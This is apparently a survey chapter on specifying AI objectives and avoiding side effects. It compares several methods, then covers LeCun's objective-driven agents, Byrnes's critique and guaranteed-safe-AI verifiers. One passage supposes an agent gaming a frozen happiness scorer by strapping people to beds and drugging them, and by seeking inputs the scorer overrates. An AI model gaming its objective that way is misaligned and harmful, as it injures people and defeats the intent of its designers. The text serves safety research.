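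Their fuller study, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), compared kinds of simulated feedback in box-pushing and driving tasks. The planner needed the fewest examples when the simulated person corrected its actions. Demonstrations helped less, partly because they gave no information about places the demonstrator did not visit. When the robot could avoid side effects completely, doing so typically raised the cost of the main task by no more than 15%. The method is meant for side effects that are unwelcome but not catastrophic, since the robot may have to cause some before it learns to avoid them.

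### What the methods need and where they fail

| Method | What people supply | Main computation | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | A range for each reward, then yes-or-no answers | Worst case over all rewards in the ranges | One wrong answer can exclude the true reward |
| Inverse reward design | A written reward and a model of the test setting | Best behavior in that setting for many candidate rewards | Avoids good surprises, and fails if no candidate is close to the true reward |
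| Questions about side effects | Lists of features that may or may not change, then answers | Plans for many combinations of permissions | Cannot ask about a feature missing from its model |
| Learned penalties with slack | Feedback on actions, and sometimes the slack | A penalty model, then a plan for both objectives | Cannot learn a penalty that depends on a missing feature |

All four methods require a lot of computation in large problems. Regan and Boutilier could compute exact minimax regret only for small MDPs, though a faster approximation had an average error well under 10%. Inverse reward design must solve a planning problem repeatedly to interpret one written utility function.

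An attribute missing from the model is a more basic obstacle. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this by removing the type of floor from the box-pushing robot's state. The robot then received approval for pushing the box in some places and disapproval in others, but it could not tell the places apart, and it caused more damage. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot knows the complete MDP, so it would never ask about a sleeping cat that the model does not include. Inverse reward design copes somewhat better, because the robot can avoid lava without having lava in its model, as long as the lava looks unfamiliar to its sensors, but it does not protect against harms that look familiar.

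People can sometimes solve the problem without changing the utility function. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' other approach, called environment shaping, a person watches what the robot plans to do and makes small changes to the surroundings, such as moving the rug. This works even if the robot has no concept of a rug, but the person has to notice the problem.

### Proposals for agents with explicit objectives

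Most general-purpose AI systems in 2026 are language models, which have no written utility function for a planner to maximize. Some researchers want to build capable agents that have one. In his lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, Yann LeCun (2024) describes an agent that uses a learned world model to predict the results of its actions. The agent searches for actions that minimize a task objective, such as the distance to Paris, plus "guardrail" objectives that nobody can change and that apply to every predicted state along the way. LeCun argues that this would make the agent controllable by design, whereas language models drift into errors as their answers get longer.

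Meta's summary, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason like animals and humans*, describes a module called the configurator that adjusts the agent's cost function for each task, while the basic costs stay fixed. LeCun suggests in his 2022 paper on the design that these basic costs could include pain, hunger, curiosity and pleasure at the joy of nearby people.

Steve Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows what to write in the fixed part of LeCun's cost function. He imagines training a neural network to score video for happy, grateful people and then freezing it. An agent could earn a very high score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin. A strong planner would also search for odd inputs that the frozen network overrates, much as Dantzig's program found the vinegar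 in his food table. LeCun's paper has only a few phrases about these details, so Byrnes filled them in himself, and LeCun could reply that he intends something else. But making the costs immutable, to protect them from tampering, would also make an omission harder to repair.

Meta built part of the design in 2025. Its V-JEPA 2 model learned to predict from video, and Meta used it to control robot arms that picked up and placed objects. The system searched for actions whose predicted result resembled a goal image. This showed planning with a readable task objective, but the objective measured only closeness to the image, with no terms for anything else the arm might disturb.

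*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes adding a check before the agent acts. The system it defines has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of violating the specification. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded the Safeguarded AI program to develop tools of this kind, but the approach is still being researched and no widely used assistant is based on it.

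Under the proposal, the world model only has to cover the effects relevant to the specification, overestimating the danger where possible. For the delivery robot, a specification might limit the chance of breakage to 1% per delivery. The verifier would then reject the short route, with its 10% risk, and accept the safe one. If nobody had put noise in the specification, the model would not need to include it, and the guarantee would hold even if the robot kept the whole building awake. The definition allows a set of specifications instead of one, so a verifier could check a plan against several versions of what people might want. Those versions would include noise only if someone had thought of it.
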